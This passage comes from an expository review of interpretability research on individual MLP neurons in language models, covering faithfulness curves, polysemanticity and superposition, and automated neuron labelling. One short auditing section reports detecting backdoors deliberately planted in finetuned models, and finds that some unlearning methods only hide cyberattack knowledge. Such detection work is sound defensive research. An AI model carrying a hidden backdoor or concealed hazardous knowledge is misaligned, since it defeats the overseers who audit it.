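The choice of score also mattered. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. RelP closed that gap, reaching near-perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons. The autoencoder circuits could also include the uninterpretable error term. Hidden activations kept their advantage when Arora and colleagues ranked neurons without counterfactual prompts, using zero as the baseline. The results on two Gemma 2 models were consistent with this.

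Two hundred nodes is a very small fraction of the total. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so a three-token prompt has almost 1.4 million nodes. If the 200 were spread evenly over 32 layers, each layer would have about six, few enough that someone who starts from one important layer could realistically study them all.

However, the held-out pairs come from the same templates as the training pairs, so they test new words more than new kinds of sentence. The 200 neurons in the circuit also only have to supply what changes between singular and plural, because every neuron outside it still contributes its mean. A small set of neurons can still have complex connections. When Arora and colleagues pruned the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 to get above 80 percent faithfulness.

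In their second test, the researchers checked whether the neurons carry the steps of a short chain of reasoning. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can go from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers wrote 50 such questions for the instruction-tuned Llama and kept the neurons whose attribution was at least 0.5 percent of the summed logits of the five most likely next tokens. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those that other researchers had found using learned features in a different model.

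They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all but the group for the general idea of a state. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, as expected if those neurons supply the intermediate step. These results are good evidence that the groups affect the answer in the way their labels suggest, but weaker evidence that they carry the computation by themselves, because the researchers hand-picked 23 of 257 neurons and chose a separate constant for each group. The natural comparison would be a random group of the same size, with its constant chosen just as freely.

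The single-neuron test is more convincing because it covers the whole dataset. Arora and colleagues took the strongest neuron in the "say a capital" group, number 8,079 in layer 23, and scaled its activation by factors from 0 to 2. This alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", in a majority of the 50 questions.

### Detection, steering and auditing

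In the second part of their series, Shone and Dunlap ask whether selected neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and the content of their output vectors. The selection required no labelled examples or further training.

The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is consistent with the information being spread over many neurons, most of which a small selection leaves out. When labels are available, a classifier is therefore usually the better detector. Neurons are more useful when there are no labels or when the user wants to see what the detector responds to.

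Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. This is weaker evidence that a few neurons carry the layer's effect than it may seem, because adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream can push a model towards a behaviour even if that neuron contributes little when the model produces the behaviour on its own. The result can be enough for a researcher who wants to control the model, but explaining the model still requires the faithfulness curve.

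Auditing is perhaps the most promising use. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the base version. Researchers had deliberately given the finetuned models hidden flaws, including backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a trigger). The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and it led to methods that find them from the weights. The base model helps a lot because the auditor has to explain only what finetuning changed. The same approach, applied to models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, suggested that most of the unlearning methods tested hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

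### How general concentration is

Researchers chose the behaviours in these successes partly because they are easy to define and measure. Tigges and colleagues instead studied text prediction as a whole. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9 percent.

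inneratom-ai replied within three weeks with results for 23 models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing each the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
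| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the total number of neurons grows 36-fold as the models get larger. This far outweighs the fall in the share needed, so the number needed rises. Larger models are therefore "sparser" only if sparsity is measured by share. The count matters more to someone who has to read the neurons.

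The reply also revises the original figure of 7.8 percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Besides the experts that the router selects, the model has a shared expert that is active on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. With the shared expert counted, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons. (The numbers fit a shared expert of 512 neurons, since 320 + 512 is 18 percent of 4,096 + 512.) Ranking all active neurons together lowers the share to 12 percent. That is still well below the 21.5 percent of the largest Gemma 3, though comparing models with such different designs is risky.

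Part of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons may come from the router, which groups tokens before they reach the neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's groups. They had not yet repeated this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used.

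These counts don't show whether a few neurons carry a particular behaviour. The researchers choose a new set of neurons for every token, so a model could use 8 percent of its neurons on each token and all of them over a page of text. Tigges and colleagues also rank neurons by activation strength, which ignores each neuron's output vector. A better ranking might keep the loss as low with fewer neurons, so the counts are best read as upper limits.

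One behaviour can also fail completely while the average loss rises only slightly. Suppose the loss averages 2.0 per token, so the limit of a 2.9 percent rise is 0.058. If subject-verb agreement determines one token in a hundred, and ablation adds 5 to the loss on those tokens alone, the correct verb becomes about 150 times less likely, but the average loss rises by only 0.05. Researchers therefore have to plot the curve for the behaviour they are studying.

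Some behaviours seem to depend on many neurons, such as the recall of facts that Shone and Dunlap studied. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) looked for neurons behind demographic bias and ranked them by a score based on differences in activation. Setting the top-ranked neuron to zero moved the model's scores on BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias, by 0.12 and 0.07 percentage points. The model's generated text did not change for five of nine prompts.

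*Fairness Pruning* attributes this to a redundant circuit that compensates for the lost neuron. That is possible, but the result would be the same if the neuron were one of hundreds with small, separate effects, or if it responded to demographic words without much influence on the answer. Measuring faithfulness and completeness for larger sets of neurons would help distinguish these explanations. A redundant set would have high faithfulness and poor completeness, many small effects would make both curves change slowly, and a neuron without influence would add nothing at any k.

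### What to do when the curve is flat

A slowly rising curve may reflect a poor ranking of the neurons. If the score ranks the important neurons around 5,000th, faithfulness stays low until k reaches about 5,000, however concentrated the effect is. The researcher should first check that the units are hidden activations, not coordinates of the MLP output, and then try a better score or, if there is enough compute, patch each neuron in the layer.

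The prompts may also mix several behaviours. If each of 100 prompts depends on a different ten neurons, any ten neurons explain about 1 percent of the average effect, and explaining all of it takes 1,000, even though each prompt's effect is highly concentrated. Splitting the prompts by type, as Nikankin and colleagues did with the four operations, or drawing a curve for each prompt would reveal this.

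If the curve stays flat after these checks, the researcher should stop looking for a few responsible neurons and describe the effect at a coarser level. The layer-level result is still valid. A direction in activation space, such as the difference between the mean activations on plural and singular prompts, can combine thousands of small contributions, and researchers can test it by intervention, as they would a neuron. They can also describe a large group of neurons if most of its members fit a few simple types, which made 3,200 arithmetic neurons manageable.

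Many real curves will fall between a sharp rise and a straight line, and there is no agreed value of k at which neuron-level work stops being worthwhile. Twenty neurons that restore 40 percent of a layer's effect may well deserve study. The researcher should publish the 40 percent figure along with the descriptions of those neurons, so that readers don't think they describe the whole layer.

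## Whether a neuron has one meaning

Suppose twenty neurons account for most of a layer's effect on subject-verb agreement, but the researcher has observed them only on prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent". On other text, a neuron that looks like a plural detector may also fire on computer code or lists of ingredients, which would make it polysemantic. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) defines a monosemantic neuron as one that activates for exactly one feature, meaning a property of the input that most people would recognise. A polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated features. The paper notes that the distinction is hard to make because people can disagree about whether a group of related features counts as one.

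### Three claims behind one word

The word "polysemantic" covers three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, which you can check by reading the texts that activate it. The second is that the neuron contributes unrelated things to the output, which requires studying its output vector and what later layers do with it. The third and strongest, superposition, is that the network as a whole has more concepts than dimensions and packs them into overlapping directions, so which concepts share a neuron is more or less arbitrary.

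A neuron can fire on unrelated inputs and still contribute only one thing. The "John" neuron described earlier, for instance, fires on text about password cracking and text about the Gospels, and adds the same name in both cases. The standard account does not separate what a neuron fires on from what it contributes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, attributes the mixed firing of neurons to superposition and to limits on what a network can represent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a consensus that interpretability has to move beyond the neuron as its unit of analysis.

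A neuron responding to several concepts also doesn't imply superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose there are two neurons and two concepts, and the first concept produces the activations (0.71, 0.71) and the second (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both concepts. But there are only as many concepts as dimensions, and the two directions are at right angles, so a 45-degree rotation gives each concept its own axis.

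*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with a single neuron that can be on or off. The text contains four equally common contexts, A to D, which never occur together, and a different token follows each one. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though a single neuron has no room for overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which very few neurons could be active at a time, in some cases only one, and the neurons were still hard to interpret.

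### How superposition makes one coordinate misleading

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out the superposition hypothesis on small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network can store more concepts than it has dimensions if the concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

For example, two neurons can represent three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). When several concepts are present, their vectors add. A later layer recovers a concept by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's direction and setting negative results to zero.

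| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recovered A | Recovered B | Recovered C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one concept is present, the later layer recovers it perfectly. When two are present, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel and it recovers nothing. But if each concept independently occurs on 1 percent of tokens, two or more coincide on only about 3 tokens in 10,000, or 1 percent of the tokens on which any of them occurs. Storing an extra concept may be worth these rare errors.

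Suppose a researcher studies a task that involves only A and B. Neuron 1 has a value of 1 for A and −0.5 for B, so it separates them perfectly and looks like an A-versus-B neuron. On wider text, a value of −0.5 could equally mean C, and a value of 0.5 could mean A at half strength or A and B together. Neither neuron has a meaning that holds on all inputs, even though the pair stores each concept along its own direction. The researcher has to find the three directions, which is what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are supposed to do.

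### The older case against neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, from the early image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata found a circuit in the same network in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of neurons for later layers to recover, and the circuit became the first example of superposition.

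Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons with one meaning and neurons with several (polysemantic neurons) in language models. They trained k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe finds the single neuron that best predicts a feature. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and scored the probes by precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that the probe detects). A neuron with high precision and low recall may represent something narrower than the label, such as French nouns instead of French. High recall with low precision is harder to interpret, because the neuron may be polysemantic or represent something broader than the label.

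"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reports neurons in the middle layers that seemed dedicated to a single feature of the context, such as the text being Python code. In the early layers, many neurons fired on large collections of unrelated short phrases. No single neuron picked out "social security", but a combination of several did. Suppose three neurons each fire on "social security" and on a separate random 1 percent of all other two-word phrases. Nearly all the phrases that activate any one neuron are then something other than "social security", but all three neurons fire together on only one in a million of those other phrases.

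The weights supported this reading. In toy models, superposition is associated with large weights and negative biases, and in Pythia this pattern was much stronger in the first quarter of the MLP layers than in the rest. Gurnee and colleagues were more cautious about the neurons that appeared to have one meaning, writing that their methods could not conclusively establish that any neuron is monosemantic. Proving this would require ruling out every other input on which the neuron might fire.

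Bricken and colleagues reported the most discouraging result, from a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that when a human rater scored how interpretable the neurons were, the median neuron got 0 out of 14, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year as the Bricken study, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

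### Cammarata's reinterpretation

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, no longer accepts the evidence from InceptionV1 or the general conclusion. For superposition to be a storage scheme, some later neuron has to recover what the network stored. According to Cammarata, nothing in the car-and-dog circuit recovers "car" from the combination of dog neurons. Cammarata knows of no published circuit that does show this kind of recovery.

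Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to weak tools for looking at neurons and to design flaws that later architectures happened to fix. With the fixes, and with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. This differs from what superposition predicts, which is that a smaller network will pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron. The retraining results are the best evidence in the essay, but they come from image models.

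For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which count the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, called poles, separately. Roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A neuron that fires positively on recipes and negatively on tax law would count as two poles with one job each. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81 percent of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and some of those neurons would do two unrelated things.

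The figure also depends on how many weak activations are included. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump whose weaker activations include MAGA hats and associates. In Cammarata's experience, lowering the cut-off mostly adds related things. When only strong activations were counted, about 97 percent of the neurons in a few small samples were not arbitrary mixtures. Some apparent second meanings turned out to be errors by the audit tool, which used only earlier text. For instance, the Titanic neuron often fires when "boat" comes next.

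Cammarata attributes most of what still looks polysemantic to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training, and those grow offshoots of their own. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step is sensible, even though "do it yourself" does not contain "iy" and looks unrelated to it.

The idea is plausible but needs a strict test, because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything. A critic could connect the top texts for the neuron that Bricken and colleagues described by going from citations to dialogue (both use quotation marks) and then to HTTP requests (both are exchanges). Watching a neuron during training is a better test than judging the finished list. Recursive generalization predicts that inputs that begin to activate the neuron will be close to those that already do, while arbitrary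 packing predicts that they often won't be. Cammarata reports that neurons grew in the predicted way everywhere he looked. This would be much more convincing if raters who did not know the hypothesis counted how often it happened, with random mixtures of texts from different neurons as a control.

The jump from a median of 0 out of 14 to 90 percent doesn't measure progress in interpretability tools alone, because the two results come from very different models and use different rubrics. The older model had one layer and an ungated nonlinearity, which may matter. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) trained MLPs on artificial data made of several clusters, each with its own rule for predicting the answer. The MLPs learned the clusters and their rules together, and their neurons specialised in particular clusters. Gated MLPs needed fewer examples than ungated ones. If real text has a similar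 structure, the gated MLPs of newer language models may have neurons that come closer to having one meaning.

### Grouping a neuron's firings by circuit

In a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, ask whether a neuron does the same computation on two texts, rather than whether the texts are "about the same thing", which is partly a matter of taste. For a strong firing, they trace which upstream neurons drive the activation and which downstream neurons use the result. They call this the firing's subcircuit. They then cluster a neuron's subcircuits and call each cluster a mode.

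*DUNE* (2026) applies a similar idea to the inputs of units in image models. Suppose a unit has weights of 2, 1 and 3 on three upstream units. An image of a dog gives upstream activations of (2, 0, 0), a violin (0, 4, 0) and an ocean (0, 1, 1). Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 1, 3). These add up to 4 in every case, so the unit's own activation is the same for all three images, but the contributions point in different directions and would fall into separate clusters. If two pictures of dogs in different settings gave nearly the same contributions, they would fall into one cluster.

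In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of the neuron's causal importance. Neurons with more than one important mode had only a few. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare Tornado mode.

This result, too, depends on a cut-off. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and the result applies to those activations. For example, a neuron might activate at 5 on the 2 percent of tokens that concern Colorado, at 1 on another 10 percent that concern cooking, and at 0 on the rest. The strongest 1 percent of its activations are all on Colorado tokens, but only two thirds of the strongest 3 percent are, and only one sixth of all its non-zero activations.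 Its activations also add up to the same total on both topics, since 5 × 2 equals 1 × 10.

It is fair to call this a Colorado neuron if later layers don't use its weak activations. Tigges and colleagues found that loss rose only slightly when they removed the weakest activations. This is good evidence for ordinary text as a whole, but a rare behaviour could still rely on weak activations.

Clustering creates another difficulty, because a method that merges subcircuits too readily will find one mode in anything. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions as baselines. A random direction in activation space is a weighted mixture of many neurons, so there is no particular reason to expect it to have a single role. The share of neurons with one mode is evidence that neurons have single roles only to the extent that it exceeds the share of random directions with one mode. Without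 that comparison, a low count of modes might be due to the clustering threshold, or to strong activations of any kind tending to come from a few similar texts.

### What a neuron contributes

Shone and Dunlap ask what a neuron adds when it fires, leaving aside what makes it fire. The neuron's output vector w is fixed, so the remaining question is whether w represents one concept or several.

To interpret w, they use the J-lens, a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes how it works. The researcher nudges the residual stream at layer ℓ, records how the final layer responds, and averages over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix Jℓ, the layer's typical influence on the output. With U as the unembedding matrix, the scores for neuron i are

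U Jℓ wᵢ

and the highest-scoring tokens show what the neuron typically promotes. Direct logit attribution corresponds to leaving out Jℓ, so it misses whatever passes through later layers.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. The "John" neuron shows how this can fit with the older findings. The automated description of when that neuron fires does not mention John, so a researcher who relied on it would not know what connects the neuron's inputs. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which makes it more reasonable to give an output vector a fixed interpretation.

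The 1 percent figure is easy to overinterpret because it counts cases rather than neurons, and only cases in which the two concepts appear together. It therefore leaves out any neuron that adds one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative, since such a neuron never adds both at once. The J-lens is also an average over many texts, so it may miss an effect that a later layer produces only in an unusual context. It describes every effect in tokens, which works better for a neuron that promotes a name than for one that adjusts, say, how formal the text is.

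It is also unclear whether "John" is one concept, since the password cracker and the evangelist have little in common besides the name. The neuron appears to supply the word, while the rest of the model determines which John the text means. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) separates the effect of a shared word from that of a shared sense by using pairs of sentences whose target words are the same or different and have the same or different senses. It measures how much the MLP activations at the target word overlap in each of the four combinations.

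A neuron that fires on both "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) may just be responding to the word, even though it looks polysemantic to someone who sorts texts by meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* concludes that word identity confounds measures of superposition. As an invented example, suppose the overlap is 0.20 when word and sense both differ, 0.45 when only the word matches, 0.35 when only the sense matches, and 0.60 when both match. Sharing the word adds 0.25 and sharing the sense adds 0.15, so the word accounts for 62.5 percent of the 0.40 increase from the lowest overlap to the highest.

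### Objections to the clean picture

The most concrete counterexample is neuron 2,941 in the fifth layer of Llama-3.1-8B. *NeuronScope* (2026) split the texts that activate it into segments, converted each into a vector representing its meaning, and found several well-separated clusters that captured different patterns. This is evidence of mixed firing, but it doesn't test what the neuron contributes. "Diy" and "do it yourself" could land in different clusters of word patterns, and so could the two Johns. The layer is also in the first quarter of the model, where Gurnee and colleagues found the most superposition in Pythia. One example doesn't show how common such neurons are, but a plan to interpret neurons in early layers should allow for them.

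testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the Goodfire results are only as general as the texts behind them. A neuron can look clean on ordinary documents and behave differently on material where an explanation would be most valuable. The post lists gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange tokens that trigger erratic behaviour, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests a useful minimum standard, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. This objection is hard to answer with more examples of the same kind. If a neuron's second job occurs on one token in ten million, a random sample of a million tokens will miss it about 90 percent of the time.

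The router may account for some of the cleanness in mixture-of-experts models. But inneratom-ai cautions against assuming this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. The router can't explain Cammarata's figure for Qwen3-32B, because that model is dense and has no router. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test that figure.

### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

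Linsefors offers a way to reconcile the theory of superposition with readable neurons. The claim covers only well-trained models near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything. Linsefors expects these models to have something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, for four reasons.

The first is noise, such as the interference between A and B in the triangle above when they occur together. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical overlap of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, which is negligible. But if 50 other concepts are active at the same strength, their random overlaps add up to about √50 × 0.016, or 0.11. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much of this interference.

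The residual stream also needs more compression than an MLP's hidden layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. The stream has to carry many signals at once, while each MLP's 14,336 hidden units only need to hold what that block computes. A network could in principle correct the errors that interference causes, but Linsefors thinks the drawbacks of doing so would probably outweigh the benefits.

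The last reason is that VPD, a method that divides a model's parameters into subcomponents, found fewer active subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons. If MLPs computed many more things than they have neurons, we would expect more active subcomponents than neurons. This evidence is weaker if VPD merged or missed some subcomponents, since that would also produce a low count.

Language models can know more facts than they have neurons even if each neuron has one meaning, because a combination of neurons can represent a fact. For example, ten neurons for the tens digit and ten for the units digit can distinguish 100 numbers. Shone and Dunlap found that the many neurons behind a fact generally relate to it, which fits this explanation better than the idea that facts are packed into arbitrary sets of neurons. The early layers of Pythia fit it less well, since neurons there fired on unrelated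 phrases and the model appeared to identify "social security" only by their combination. Pythia models have ungated MLPs, so the experiment is worth repeating on current models.

### A neuron found on one narrow task

A narrow task gives almost no information about whether a neuron has one meaning. Suppose a neuron fires on every plural subject and on 2 percent of all other tokens. It looks perfect on agreement prompts. But if plural subjects make up 2 percent of ordinary text, about half of the neuron's firings in that text are on other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same problem in choosing data for a probe. If the examples are politicians' names and random tokens, the probe cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for people in general. Replacing the random tokens with other people's names leaves the probe unable to distinguish a neuron for politicians from one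 for politics.

The two accounts lead to different expectations about the other half of the firings. If the network packs concepts arbitrarily, "plural subject" describes the neuron only on these prompts, and switching the neuron off may damage unrelated abilities. The researcher would do better to look for a direction or an SAE feature. If Cammarata is right, the other firings are probably related, so the label is likely too narrow but not wrong. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a good example from Llama-3.1-8B, where a group of 28 neurons in the same layer adds numbers in base 10, both in sums and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. Someone who found these neurons with a question about weekdays could easily have called them calendar neurons.

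The mode analysis suggests a different error. Prompts about storms could lead a researcher to the Colorado neuron through its rare Tornado mode, and the label "tornado" would then miss nearly everything the neuron does. On Shone and Dunlap's account, it is safer to interpret what the neuron contributes than when it fires, because its output vector is the same on every text. An interpretation of that vector should carry over from the task to other text, provided the sign is right, but the firing conditions may not carry over at all. Linsefors's argument supports interpreting hidden units individually, but it does not support doing the same with coordinates of the residual stream.

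Before giving the neuron a general name, the researcher should record its activations on varied text and sample from their whole range, weak and strong, positive and negative. The published description should include the cut-off, since "fires on plural subjects in its top 1 percent of activations" is a different claim from "fires on plural subjects". Neurons in early layers need larger samples than those in middle layers. If the neuron has unrelated functions, the original finding can still be correct in a more limited form. The neuron may carry grammatical number on agreement prompts whatever it does elsewhere, and an explanation of agreement often requires no more than that.

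## Whether the description of a neuron is right

Even a neuron with a single meaning can get the wrong label. Researchers usually run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages that activate the neuron most (its top-activating examples), and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. If the top ten passages all contain plural nouns, the neuron is labeled "the plural neuron", and other researchers may use that label without reading any others.

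### How a neuron gets its label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label neurons and to check the labels. GPT-4 generates a label from the passages that activate the neuron most. In a separate run, it predicts from the label alone how strongly the neuron fires on each token of a set of passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect label scores 1 and a useless one about 0. The project labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly, though more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

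*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did the same for all 458,752 neurons of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, at under five cents each. Its corpus combines chatbot conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text. For each neuron, a language model generates 25 candidate labels, each from 10 to 20 top passages with the strongest tokens highlighted. The label with the best simulation score goes into the database.

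The passages for neuron 8,883 in the last layer show why one proposed label is not enough. They included a notice to shareholders and a software bug report, so a hurried reader could easily have settled for a label about technical information and official documents. That label scored 0.01, while another, about word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB", scored 0.86.

Choi and colleagues also had a human expert label 100 neurons. The expert could revise each label after seeing its score and spent 3.6 minutes per neuron. On fresh passages, the human labels averaged 0.55 and the automated ones 0.61. When the simulator was a general-purpose model instead of one trained for the task, the averages fell to 0.34 and 0.38. The score therefore depends heavily on the simulator, which makes it risky to compare scores across studies. The GPT-2 project's average was 0.151, but it used a different model,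 corpus and simulator.

### The top of the range

If a neuron fires clearly on 1 percent of the tokens in a 10-billion-token corpus, it fires 100 million times. Twenty top passages with one firing each together contain one in five million of those firings.

This is a particular problem for researchers who start from a layer-level signal. They picked the neuron because it matters on "The parents", where its activation may be only 0.9. If the same neuron reaches 15 on lists of surnames, its label in the database will describe surnames. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that neurons with high attribution sometimes have activations outside the top percentile, so the labels may not describe the text on which those neurons matter.

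A researcher can also get the wrong label by overlooking the sign of a neuron's activation. Choi and colleagues label positive and negative activations separately, and one of their neurons is most positive on phrases such as "east coast" and most negative on places in the Pacific Northwest. The researcher has to use the label for the sign the neuron takes on the task prompts.

Sampling from the whole range of activations gives a fairer measure of how well a label fits. As in the earlier Colorado example, the fit can depend heavily on the cut-off, so it is best to publish it for each band of activation.

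### One neuron in four corpora

Top passages also depend on the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the same unmodified BERT model: 164,246 from Quora questions, 58,645 from a question-answering set based on Wikipedia, 203,736 from Wikipedia at large, and 198,085 from online novels.

Among the Quora questions, those that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering set, the top sentences began with dates and reported events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Each set alone suggests an obvious label, but the three labels are unrelated.

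To find out how common this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any property that several of them shared. Each set contained either the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, the ten that most strongly activated a random direction in the same space, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

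| Type of set | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The sentences that most activate a neuron clearly have more in common than random sentences do. But the sentences that most activate a random direction showed patterns just as often, even though nobody would expect a random direction to represent a concept. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have one.

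Of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues give, one is that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, which let a linear classifier tell the four corpora apart with high accuracy. Another is that similar sentences lie close together. Suppose one corpus has sentences about songs near the point (3, 1) and recipes near (1, 2), while another has battles near (4, 0) and football near (0, 3). The sentences with the highest first coordinate are all about songs in one corpus and all about battles in the other, although the axis represents neither topic. The top sentences along a random direction would look just as coherent, because some cluster always lies furthest along it.

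The remaining cause is variation between annotators, who reported from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set on average. A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly in the top-ten lists. In the Quora corpus, the 1 percent of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48 percent of all top-ten places, though the illusion persisted without them.

Some meanings did hold across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. In any single corpus, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed one in all four corpora, so most trends found in one corpus did not appear in at least one of the others. But 1.9 percent is still far more than chance would produce, which is about one in 13 million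 pairs if the corpora are independent.

These "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, read at a marker token that opens each sentence, not hidden units of an MLP. Vijayakumar's survey still classifies the study under MLP neurons, and Shone and Dunlap list it among the findings that turned the field away from neurons. Coordinates and random directions tied, which is unsurprising in a space with little reason to have meaningful axes. That result doesn't carry over to hidden units, which do have a privileged basis. Differences between corpora and annotators' readiness to see patterns, however, can mislead researchers about any unit. Testing on a second corpus exposed the error, which testing a label on new Quora questions would not have done.

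### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label makes a prediction, which is that the neuron fires on text that fits the label and stays quiet on other text. Two ratios measure how well the prediction holds:

precision = (inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron) / (inputs that fit the label)

recall = (inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron) / (inputs that activate the neuron)

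Gurnee and colleagues used the neuron to predict the feature, but here the label predicts the neuron, so precision and recall are swapped. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

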